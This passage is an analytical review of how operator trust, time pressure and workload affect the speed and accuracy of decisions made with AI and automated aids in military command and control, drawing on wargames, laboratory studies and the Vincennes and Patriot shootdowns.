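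Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. The eight seconds therefore covers only the time the software took to generate plans, and someone still has to check which ones would work. The Air Force has not published how long that checking took, though it could add substantially to the total decision time.

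If one person checks the plans one after another and spends two minutes on each, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews needed without the software. At that rate, checking three takes about 6 minutes and saves about 10 minutes compared with working without the software.

Some of the checked plans will fail. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), about 70% of recommendations in one case were valid, and adjusting a single algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. A crew with several plans for the same problem has to start over only if every plan it checks fails. This is more likely if the plans share a flaw, such as missing weather data, than if they fail for separate reasons.

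| Plans checked | Every plan is sound | Each plan has a separate 30% chance of failing | 30% chance that all plans fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 min | 6.9 min | 6.9 min |
| 3 | 6.1 min | 6.6 min | 10.9 min |
| 10 | 20.1 min | 20.1 min | 24.9 min |

The times in every row but the last are under 16 minutes. Even a very distrustful operator has little reason to check all ten plans, because she can start at the top of the list and stop at the first sound one. If each plan has an independent 30% chance of failing, she needs 1.4 checks on average and finishes in about 3 minutes. If her commander wants three sound plans to choose from, she needs about 4.3 checks on average and finishes in just under 9 minutes. In this example, distrust eliminates the crew's time advantage only if it makes her keep checking after she has found enough sound plans.

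The published figures for DASH-2 are too inconsistent to support more than a rough estimate. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), an airman who took part puts the unaided time at about 10 minutes. By that figure, checking three plans saves only 4 minutes, and checking five saves nothing. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told the same outlet that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, but going from 16 minutes to eight seconds would be 120 times faster. The two officers may have been describing different measurements.

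Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours, so even an operator who distrusted the software could not check them all. The tools ranked their solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. With this many options, the operator depends mainly on that ranking, and checking the top few plans would not reveal a better one ranked 200th.

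### Later trials in the series

In DASH-3, later in 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce more complicated plans, such as those covering a bomber's route, refuelling and protection from air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Crews without the tools typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were both viable and tactically valid.

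With a tool that good, distrust adds little time. An operator who spent two minutes checking every plan, and started again from scratch on the 3% that failed, would average about 3.6 minutes instead of 1. She would be faster alone only if each check took more than 17 minutes. The 19 minutes for unaided work probably understates how long a crew takes to reach a usable plan, because about half of the human options were not viable and those plans would need checking too.

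These figures come from an Air Force public affairs office, and they compare the best tool with typical crews. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or by what standard. The trial also did not properly test the weakness that Claude had described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, was sceptical at first, but said that her trust grew as she saw that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. An output like that still needs work, but the user does not have to start again. If finishing it took a fifth of the unaided time, that would be about 4 minutes instead of 19. But Nguyen's trust was a result of the time the tools had saved her, not the cause of it.

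A follow-on trial in May 2026 linked three tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to draft plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says that a week earlier a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. This is closer to decision time than the earlier figures because Sochia was counting finished work. But some of the gain may have come from the team's extra week of practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Linking tools also adds chances for error. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right 73% of the time.

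In the most recent sprint, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory gave crews and developers real-time measurements of every run with and without the tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes this setup but gives no times or viability rates. If the laboratory also recorded how much each operator trusted the tools and which outputs they checked, it could use those records to test the argument about trust and speed far better than it could with any headline figure.

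### Response times to unreliable alerts

Laboratory researchers have timed people more precisely, mostly as they responded to alerts rather than plans. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) interrupted participants' tracking task with warnings and varied the warnings' predictive value. Participants earned bonuses or paid penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded.

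Operators responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. When the share of true warnings was middle to low, their response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long. An average would hide this split and make it look as if everyone hesitated a little.

Getty and colleagues also found that participants' strategies were essentially optimal given the bonuses and penalties. Someone who left the tracking task for every warning would have lost money by responding to false ones. Persuading participants to trust the warnings more, without improving the warnings themselves, would have made them respond faster but earn less.

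The security analysts who took 40% longer when 86% of their alerts were false fit the same pattern. Other studies found little or no delay. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert that was right only about three times in four helped them. For the first 12 pilots, it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and for another 12, it made four false alarms for every miss.

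In Wickens and Colcombe's study, pilots took about nine seconds to respond in both groups, with no significant overall difference. The group with more false alarms was about a second slower when the tracking task was easy, and also when the alert had an extra "maybe" level. But the study was a weak test of whether false alarms slow people down, because the groups' false-alarm rates were similar. By the counts in the paper, 72% of ordinary two-level alerts were true in the group with more false alarms, compared with 78% in the other. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the delay could grow in systems where most alerts are false.

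Real air traffic control provides a stronger counterexample. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. This was unexpected because some accounts of aircraft collisions partly blame the "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore or delay acting on true ones (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009, the journal version of the study).

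The likely explanation is that controllers don't wait for the alert. They often acted before it came because they were already watching the same aircraft on radar. An alert that only confirms what the controller has seen needs no further checking, so it hardly matters how often such alerts are false. Laboratory participants had to turn away from another task to deal with each warning, and that switch can cause a delay. The radar study is limited because facilities also differ in traffic and staffing, and busy facilities could have both more false alerts and faster controllers.

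### Separating distrust from bad advice

Most of these studies varied the tool's reliability rather than people's trust in it. A less reliable tool probably lowers trust, but it also gives people more false alarms to work through and good reason to be careful, which would slow down even someone with no feelings about the tool. To attribute the delay to distrust, researchers have to compare people who trust the same tool to different degrees.

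In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants in an online task reported whether they trusted the AI's assessment and how confident they were in their own decision. They spent more time on trials where they did not trust the AI, which supports the usual argument that low trust slows decisions. But they also spent more time when they were less confident in their own decision, and this association was stronger (a coefficient of −0.13, against −0.07 for trust).

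Neither association shows what caused the delay. A blurred image could take longer to judge and also make the participant doubt both her own answer and the AI's. The delay would then look like an effect of distrust, even though the difficulty of the image had caused it.

One result in the same study contradicts the argument. Among people using an AI with low accuracy, those with low trust tended to be very fast, probably because they had decided that its assessments were not worth considering. Distrust seems to have slowed people only while they thought the AI might be right.

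A cleaner method is to change a tool's reputation without changing its accuracy, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their nine-country aircraft survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports that, among respondents who did best during practice, about 20% switched to the AI's advice when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. Those who did worst during practice switched at about the same rate however the AI was described. A tool's reputation can therefore change how willing skilled people are to follow it, but these results cover whether respondents switched, not how long they took.

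Researchers can also raise or lower trust, without making a tool better or worse, by varying whether it agrees with its user. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians to prioritise simulated casualties in the kind of scenario where experts disagree. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. However, a disagreement would take time to think through, so researchers would have to create distrust in one set of cases and measure decision speed in another.

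Testing the argument would require an experiment that randomly assigns operators to hear a good or bad report about the same tool, then measures the speed and accuracy of their decisions. If those who heard the bad report took longer and were no more accurate, their distrust would have slowed them without benefit. If they took longer and caught more errors, the experimenter would have to decide whether catching those errors justified the extra time. If they were just as fast, the claim that distrustful operators check more would be doubtful, at least for that kind of task.

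### What a delay can buy

The claim that checking isn't worth the delay has the least support of the four. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, the pilots with more false alarms were far better at telling dangerous from harmless traffic. Their sensitivity score (d′, where 0 means guessing) was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the others. For someone who makes both kinds of error equally often, these scores correspond to about 95% and 83% correct.

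Wickens and Colcombe attribute part of the improvement to slower responses, which gave participants more time to see where the aircraft were heading. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain so large an improvement. Delay alone can't account for it, because the groups hardly differed in average response time. The second group's alert was also slightly better at distinguishing dangerous traffic.

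*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) examined a delay that came from the AI instead of the person. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's assessment. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

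When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either version (87.1% and 90.3% correct). When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the slower version gave people time to form their own impression, so a wrong marker made them hesitate instead of complying. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in accuracy, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

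Some designers add a delay for users who trust the AI highly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that adapts to its user's current level of trust. When trust is high, the user sees the AI's prediction but must wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. The hypothesis is that the pause will reduce misplaced reliance and improve accuracy.

### Time lost to a plan that nobody checked

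Too much trust can make decisions slower as well as less accurate. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a planning game set in the Pacific that staff officers at the US Army War College played on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. The players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

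The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, this deference delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. They describe one team, with no comparison team that planned without the assistant, and people also become attached to bad plans of their own. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, which might have accounted for the resource limits. Still, one case is enough to refute the claim that trust always makes a staff faster. Comparing the plan with the list of available forces at the start could have saved much of that half hour.

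The game also shows what is missing from the earlier time formula. If nobody checks a wrong plan, the staff works on it for some time, d, before discovering the error, and only then starts again. Let e be the chance that the plan is wrong and s the chance that a check would reveal this. A check then shortens the average decision if:

e × s × d > c

The unaided time u drops out, because the staff has to start again whenever it finds the error. A check only spares it the time it would have spent on the bad plan. (This assumes that checks never condemn a sound plan. If they sometimes do, the staff loses u each time for nothing.)

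Suppose d is 30 minutes, as in the game, and a check catches 80% of wrong plans. If 30% of a tool's plans are wrong, a check saves time on average if it takes less than 7.2 minutes. If only 3% are wrong, as with the best tool in DASH-3, the check has to take less than 43 seconds. So an operator who always makes two-minute checks speeds up decisions with the worse tool but slows them down with the better one.

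### Operators who reject a tool outright

The formula with v in it leaves out operators who never consider the tool's output. The War Zone reports that during tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help him, because he was convinced it would endanger him. Although he strongly distrusted the assistant, he spent no time checking its advice.

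Whether someone who ignores a tool decides quickly depends on the task. A person who can identify an aircraft at a glance loses no time by ignoring the tool's label, and may even save the second it takes to read it. But a staff that discards a machine's plan has to write its own, which took 16 minutes in DASH-2. Thompson is right that people who abandon a good planning tool lose its speed, but a count of checks would not capture this kind of delay.

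An operator may therefore spend the most time when her distrust is moderate. Suppose a plan takes 16 minutes to write by hand, a staff would waste 30 minutes on a wrong plan before noticing, and a two-minute check always reveals whether a plan is sound. The operator can accept the machine's plan, check it, or discard it and write her own. The expected times, ignoring the few seconds the tool takes, depend on how likely she thinks the plan is to be sound.

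| Her estimate that the plan is sound | Accept it unchecked | Check it | Discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.3 min | 2.8 min | 16 min |
| 65% | 16.1 min | 7.6 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 41.4 min | 16.4 min | 16 min |

An operator who wants the quickest sound plan should check the AI's plan when she puts the chance that it is sound between about 13% and 93%. Above that range she should accept the plan, and below it she should discard it unread. A fall in trust from 95% to 65% makes her start checking, and a further fall to 10% makes her stop. This would explain why distrust went with slower decisions in the online task but with very fast ones when the AI was poor. A study could also miss a strong relationship between trust and checking if it tested only for a straight line.

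### When a check is worth the delay

Time is only one of the things at stake, and in an air defence cabin it is rarely the most important. The rule for saving time has a more general form. A check is worth making if:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of the delay

If the operator checks the tool's answer against the same outdated map that caused the error, her chance of catching it is close to zero, and the check isn't worth even a few seconds. The delay also keeps her from other work, such as dealing with the next track in the queue.

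Suppose a tool labels a track as a missile heading for an air base. In these conditions, 5% of such labels are wrong because the track is really an airliner with 150 people on board. Calling the aircraft by radio and looking for its transponder signal takes 20 seconds and would reveal the mistake four times in five. Waiting 20 seconds also makes a real missile 10 percentage points more likely to get through, and one that did would kill 30 people.

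The check saves an average of 6 lives (0.05 × 0.8 × 150) and the delay loses about 2.9 (0.95 × 0.10 × 30), so the operator should check even though the tool is right 19 times in 20. A commander who thinks killing civilians is worse than failing to stop a missile can give those deaths more weight, which strengthens the case for checking. The check might also wrongly clear a real missile. If it did so 5% of the time, and the missile then always got through, about 1.3 more lives would be lost on average, and the operator should still check.

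Now suppose the radar picks up the track much later, so that waiting 20 seconds raises the chance of a hit by 40 percentage points. The delay then causes 11.4 deaths on average, while the check still prevents only 6. The operator should fire at once, even though the tool and the 5% chance of a terrible mistake are the same. Nobody does this arithmetic with a missile on the way, so a unit would have to do it beforehand and turn the answer into a standing instruction, such as to make the radio call whenever the track is more than a certain distance away.

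Without such an instruction, the operator will replace the 5% error rate with her own estimate, based on how much she trusts the labels. If two recent false alarms have convinced her that 20% of the labels are wrong, she will expect the check to save 24 lives and the delay to cause about 10 deaths. She will make the radio call even when the missile is close, which on average loses 5.4 more lives than it saves. If a long run of correct labels has convinced her that only 1% are wrong, she will skip the call even when the missile is far enough away to leave time for it. She will decide 20 seconds sooner, but on average about three more people will die.

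## Reliance under time pressure and heavy workload

Whether low trust in a tool slows an operator down depends on what the situation allows her to do. If she has 15 seconds left, she cannot check the tool's label with a radio call that takes 20, however little she trusts it. Military writers describe the most demanding situations as "high tempo", which covers at least four conditions: short deadlines, several tasks at once, high stakes and little feedback. These conditions do not all affect reliance in the same way, but they usually occur together in operations, and experimenters often change two of them while naming only one.

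### What high tempo consists of

A short deadline can leave an operator no time to check a tool's output or work out the answer herself. Suppose she has 15 seconds to classify a track, but checking takes 20 and working out the answer takes 30. She can only follow the tool or guess. If her guesses are right 60% of the time and she believes the tool is right 65% of the time, she should follow it, even though she would check nearly every output if she had a minute. Her trust is equally low in both cases, but it slows her down only when she has time to check. A deadline can also reduce reliance, because an operator who already has her own answer may have no time to consider the tool's.

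When an operator has several tasks at once, each check takes time from another task, even if no single decision has a deadline. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) cites work by Skitka and colleagues in which people used an automated aid more as its information became harder to verify, regardless of how reliable that information was. The Army aviators in the flight simulation also accepted automation more often when their workload was higher. A busy operator also knows less about each track herself, so she has less to compare the tool's output with.

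High stakes make checking a tool's advice more valuable, but they may also make the delay more harmful, as in the example of the airliner and the missile. Experimenters cannot put anyone in danger, but they can describe a decision as high-risk. In one study that Fike and colleagues reviewed, this description affected stated trust more than reliance.

Little feedback works more slowly than the other conditions, by leaving an operator's reliance wherever a briefing or her first few experiences put it.

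### Deadlines and the order of advice

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short explanation.

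Some volunteers saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer first. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half of them saw two timers, one counting down the whole session and the other giving a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

| | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Poor advice matched, no timers | Poor advice matched, timers |
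|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the AI's advice first gave the same answer as the AI much more often when its advice was wrong or inferior. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. The 60-second timer did not force anyone to stop, because it kept counting into negative numbers. Volunteers took 41 seconds on average, so they stopped checking while they still had time.

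The rise from 41% to 59% probably overstates how much more people copied the AI, because the measure counts every match with poor advice, and someone in a hurry may choose an inferior medicine without help. The volunteers' scores barely fell, since accepting advice faster also meant accepting more good advice. At these rates, a volunteer working under time pressure for 20 minutes would earn about 22 points with advice first, 17 with advice afterwards and 14 with none. Showing the advice first is clearly better if a wrong answer is no worse than an unanswered puzzle. An air defence crew cannot assume that, because shooting at an airliner is far worse than leaving it unclassified for another minute.

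In an earlier experiment with 159 volunteers, timers did not significantly increase overreliance (51% without timers and 56% with them). Each volunteer alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. People who had worked against the clock kept working fast after the timer was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If crews behave the same way, operators in a unit that trains only at full speed may skip checks even on quiet days.

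The effect of time pressure also depends on when it is applied. Cao and colleagues (2023), whose work Swaroop and colleagues review, gave people less time either to form an initial answer or to revise it after seeing the AI's. Less time for the initial answer did not consistently increase reliance, while less time for revision usually reduced it, presumably because people kept their initial answer.

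Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a different result with X-ray images of luggage. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came first, the shorter time reduced performance as much with the aid as without it, but when the advice came after the participant's own inspection, the shorter time reduced performance only among those working alone. In the alien task, advice in either order seemed to prevent most of the drop in performance.

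The difference may be due to how much checking each task required. A volunteer can check a proposed medicine against the rules faster than she can find one herself, so early advice saves work. A screener who reads "no weapon" still has to search the whole bag to confirm it. Military tools produce both kinds of output. An operator can check the label on one track against a second sensor, but has to do a full search to verify an empty threat list.

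In the luggage task, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure never improved their performance, even though it left them only a few seconds to find reasons for disagreeing with the aid. Researchers had thought that a deadline might stop people from wrongly overruling a good tool.

### Heavy workload and a distrusted tool

Unlike the alien and luggage experiments, which varied time and advice, Daly's experiment gave some participants a special reason to distrust the tool. It is close to the test proposed earlier, in which operators hear a good or bad report about the same software. Daly recruited 40 officers and cadets from the Air Force's graduate school and a university training detachment to play weapons directors, who guide fighters from an airborne radar aircraft. Software recommended which aircraft to send against which threat. Participants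 could accept recommendations one by one, accept them all with a single menu command, or direct each aircraft by hand with at least three mouse clicks.

Half the participants read that an enemy cyberattack had temporarily taken down the system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The design chart labels this condition 85% reliable, but the only change Daly describes is the briefing. Separately, half the participants had to manage about 2.5 times as many aircraft on both sides.

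| Briefing | Workload | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem reported | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No problem reported | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Possible tampering | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Possible tampering | High | 3.38 | 62% |

Officers who had heard about the attack had similarly low trust in the system whether or not they were busy, but the busy ones accepted 20 percentage points more of its recommendations. They still doubted the advice but apparently followed it because they could not direct so many aircraft by hand. An observer who only counted accepted recommendations would have wrongly concluded that the workload had restored their trust.

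Each group had only ten people, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 37 points. Daly concludes that workload changes the relationship between trust and use, because it raised acceptance significantly in the low-trust groups but not in the high-trust ones. A direct comparison of the two increases, 20 points and 2 points, is less conclusive, with a p-value of about 0.055 calculated from the published averages. The high-trust groups also had less room to rise because their acceptance was already above 80%.

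The experiment measured how many recommendations people accepted, not how long each decision took. Directing an aircraft by hand takes more clicks, so the distrustful officers with light workloads, who had time to spare, probably spent longer on each one. Under a heavy workload, distrust would add less time but lead to more errors if the software really had been corrupted.

Daly proposed, before Thompson, that an enemy staff could be slowed by undermining its trust in its decision-support tools. He added that real tampering might do the most damage when the staff was too busy to act on its suspicions. He suggested that defenders add people when a system is in doubt, so that each person has fewer aircraft to manage. A warning about the software would be much less useful to a crew that had no time to act on it.

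### Information aids and decision aids

What a tool displays matters more if busy operators follow whatever is on the screen. An information aid organises evidence, for example by listing the distances between units, while a decision aid ranks the options or names the best one.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared information aids with decision aids in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units within seconds while doing a second task. They worked unaided, with an information aid or with one of three decision aids. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. People were faster with a correct aid than with no aid. When the more reliable aids erred, the decision aids reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. In the 60% condition, errors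 by either kind of aid harmed performance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that the harm was greatest with the aid that named a single best option.

Whether a decision aid or an information aid is better depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose people with a decision aid are right 95% of the time when the aid is correct and 60% when it is wrong, and people with an information aid are right 90% of the time when it is correct and 80% when it is wrong.

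| Share of the tool's outputs that are right | Accuracy with decision aid | Accuracy with information aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 86% |
| 80% | 88% | 88% |
| 95% | 93% | 89.5% |

On these invented figures, the information aid gives better results below 80% accuracy, and the decision aid gives better results above it. But staff who most want to avoid the worst mistakes may prefer the information aid even to a decision aid that is right 95% of the time, because they lose far less when the information aid is wrong.

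Trained people show a similar pattern. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for handling ice on their aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with unaided pilots, pilots with either aid made more correct decisions when the aid was right and fewer when it was wrong. The loss was larger with the aid that made recommendations. Pilots often followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

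Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and log its carbon dioxide level every minute. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also recommended repairs, and a third carried them out once the student approved. All three improved performance, and misplaced reliance did not depend on which aid the students had.

The two simulations may conflict less than they seem to, because the important difference may be whether an aid shows evidence or states an answer. Even the simplest aid in the space capsule gave students a diagnosis, whereas the information aid in the targeting task left people to draw their own conclusion. Sarter and Schroeder's result fits this explanation less well, since both of their aids stated where the ice was and one still did more harm than the other.

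Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier work with the same capsule, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked all the readings that would have exposed the error. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip those readings. Few of those who checked them all accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the main problem was incomplete checking rather than a considered decision to trust the aid.

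Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that participants spent more time checking an aid's fault diagnosis when the aid would make the repair unless they vetoed it than when it only gave advice. A system that acts by default might be expected to reduce checking. However, the veto system gave participants a fixed interval in which to object, so the two groups were under different time pressure. The veto group may have checked more because the design set aside time for it.

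Combat identification aids are often most dangerous when they get no answer. Such an aid sends a radio query to a soldier or vehicle and waits for a friendly transponder to reply. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder is broken. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands simulated one of these aids and found that participants adjusted their reliance on the "unknown" response more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. A soldier in a firefight cannot work out that reliability herself, because it depends on how many friendly troops are nearby and how many of their transponders work.

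### Conflict alerts and the cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers have worked for decades with alerts that are often wrong. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones just as quickly as other controllers did. In that sample, 47% of alerts were unhelpful, but other studies report higher shares. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route centres were nuisance alerts.

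The estimates of nuisance alerts were based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This is a sensible way to find unnecessary alerts, but it cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect, because important alerts that controllers had stopped responding to could also look like nuisances. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by using radar tracks to judge whether each alert was true.

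According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 11 months of conflict alerts from a system in West African upper airspace and classified 313 of the 315 as false. Many controllers would never have seen a true alert, and a controller who expected every alert to be false would almost always be right. Two true alerts are too few for any study of that system to measure whether controllers responded to them more slowly.

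Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that experienced controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but that their performance degraded significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal. False alarms were the bigger problem for the students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Controllers watching the traffic themselves can dismiss a false alarm quickly, but they have to find the conflict without help when the aid misses it.

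Controllers also often spot a conflict before the alert sounds. An air defence operator who is following 30 tracks and a surface battle may not spot a threat before the alert does, so false alarms could still slow her down.

### Analysts in security operations centres

Computer security analysts face a similar problem with volume in security operations centres, where they monitor an organisation's networks and sort a continuous stream of alerts, most of which may be harmless. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, simulated this work with an AI tool that recommended a severity level for each alert. Participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional analysts. Some alerts were clear, while others were ambiguous or deliberately misleading.

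Over time, some participants accepted more of the tool's recommendations and made faster decisions. Others kept verifying its output by hand and often overruled it, even after it had begun to perform well. Malamas and Koutras attribute the difference largely to early experience. Participants who first saw a run of correct recommendations came to accept them almost automatically, while those who received a misleading one early on continued to doubt the tool.

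People who link low trust to slow decisions would expect this pattern, but the experiment is weak evidence for the cause. Every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so the sceptics and the believers had met the same early errors. They must have differed in whether they noticed those errors or how they reacted to them. To show that early failures produce lasting distrust, an experiment would need to randomly give some analysts a bad start and others a good one.

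Participants were also more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and some cited the tool's tone as a reason for accepting its advice. Even sceptical participants were sometimes persuaded by confident phrasing. People in a hurry may judge advice by its tone instead of checking it, because noticing the tone takes no extra time, but a language model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

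### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had tracked the airliner correctly.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the system's data tapes. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route, but members of the crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

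The crew of USS Vincennes faced every part of high tempo. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle throughout. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark, whose crew had not fired at the attacking aircraft. The airliner did not answer Vincennes's radio warnings, so the crew got no feedback that might have corrected them.

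Nothing in the investigation's account suggests that anyone rejected the altitude figures because they doubted Aegis, although people sometimes describe the shootdown as a failure to trust a system that was right. The crew believed the aircraft was a fighter partly because the ship's own equipment had picked up a military transponder code. The investigators thought an operator had probably left the equipment's search area over Bandar Abbas airfield, where it could receive a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew therefore relied on the transponder code, which they attached to the wrong track, and misread the altitude figures.

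In his report, Fogarty attributed the misreading to stress, fixation on the task and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit their expectations. Manzey and colleagues describe a comparable mistake among the students in the space capsule, some of whom opened the readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis but did not take them in. The students' mistaken belief came from an automated aid, whereas on Vincennes it passed from person to person over the ship's internal voice circuits.

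The display made the error easier because the large screens in the operations room did not show altitude. Operators had to read it from a small text display and compare successive figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and recommended examining ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Greater trust in Aegis would not have helped an operator who believed that it showed a descent.

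Waiting alone did not help either. Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off until it was about half that distance away, and the reports he received in the meantime repeated the same mistake. A second person reading the altitude independently could have exposed the mistake in seconds. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not fighting the gunboats, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

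### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defence system made the opposite kind of error during the invasion of Iraq, when its software misclassified friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 it labelled a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot battery shot down the aircraft, killing both airmen. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry. The Tornado had not responded correctly to the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder was faulty.

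The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and did not prepare them to recognise false alarms. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they had to cover many weapons from around the world. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited view of the surrounding air traffic.

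On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By published accounts, the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired after the crew had made its launchers ready, without anyone reviewing a recommendation and approving that particular shot. People had decided to rely on the system's classification earlier, when they chose the mode.

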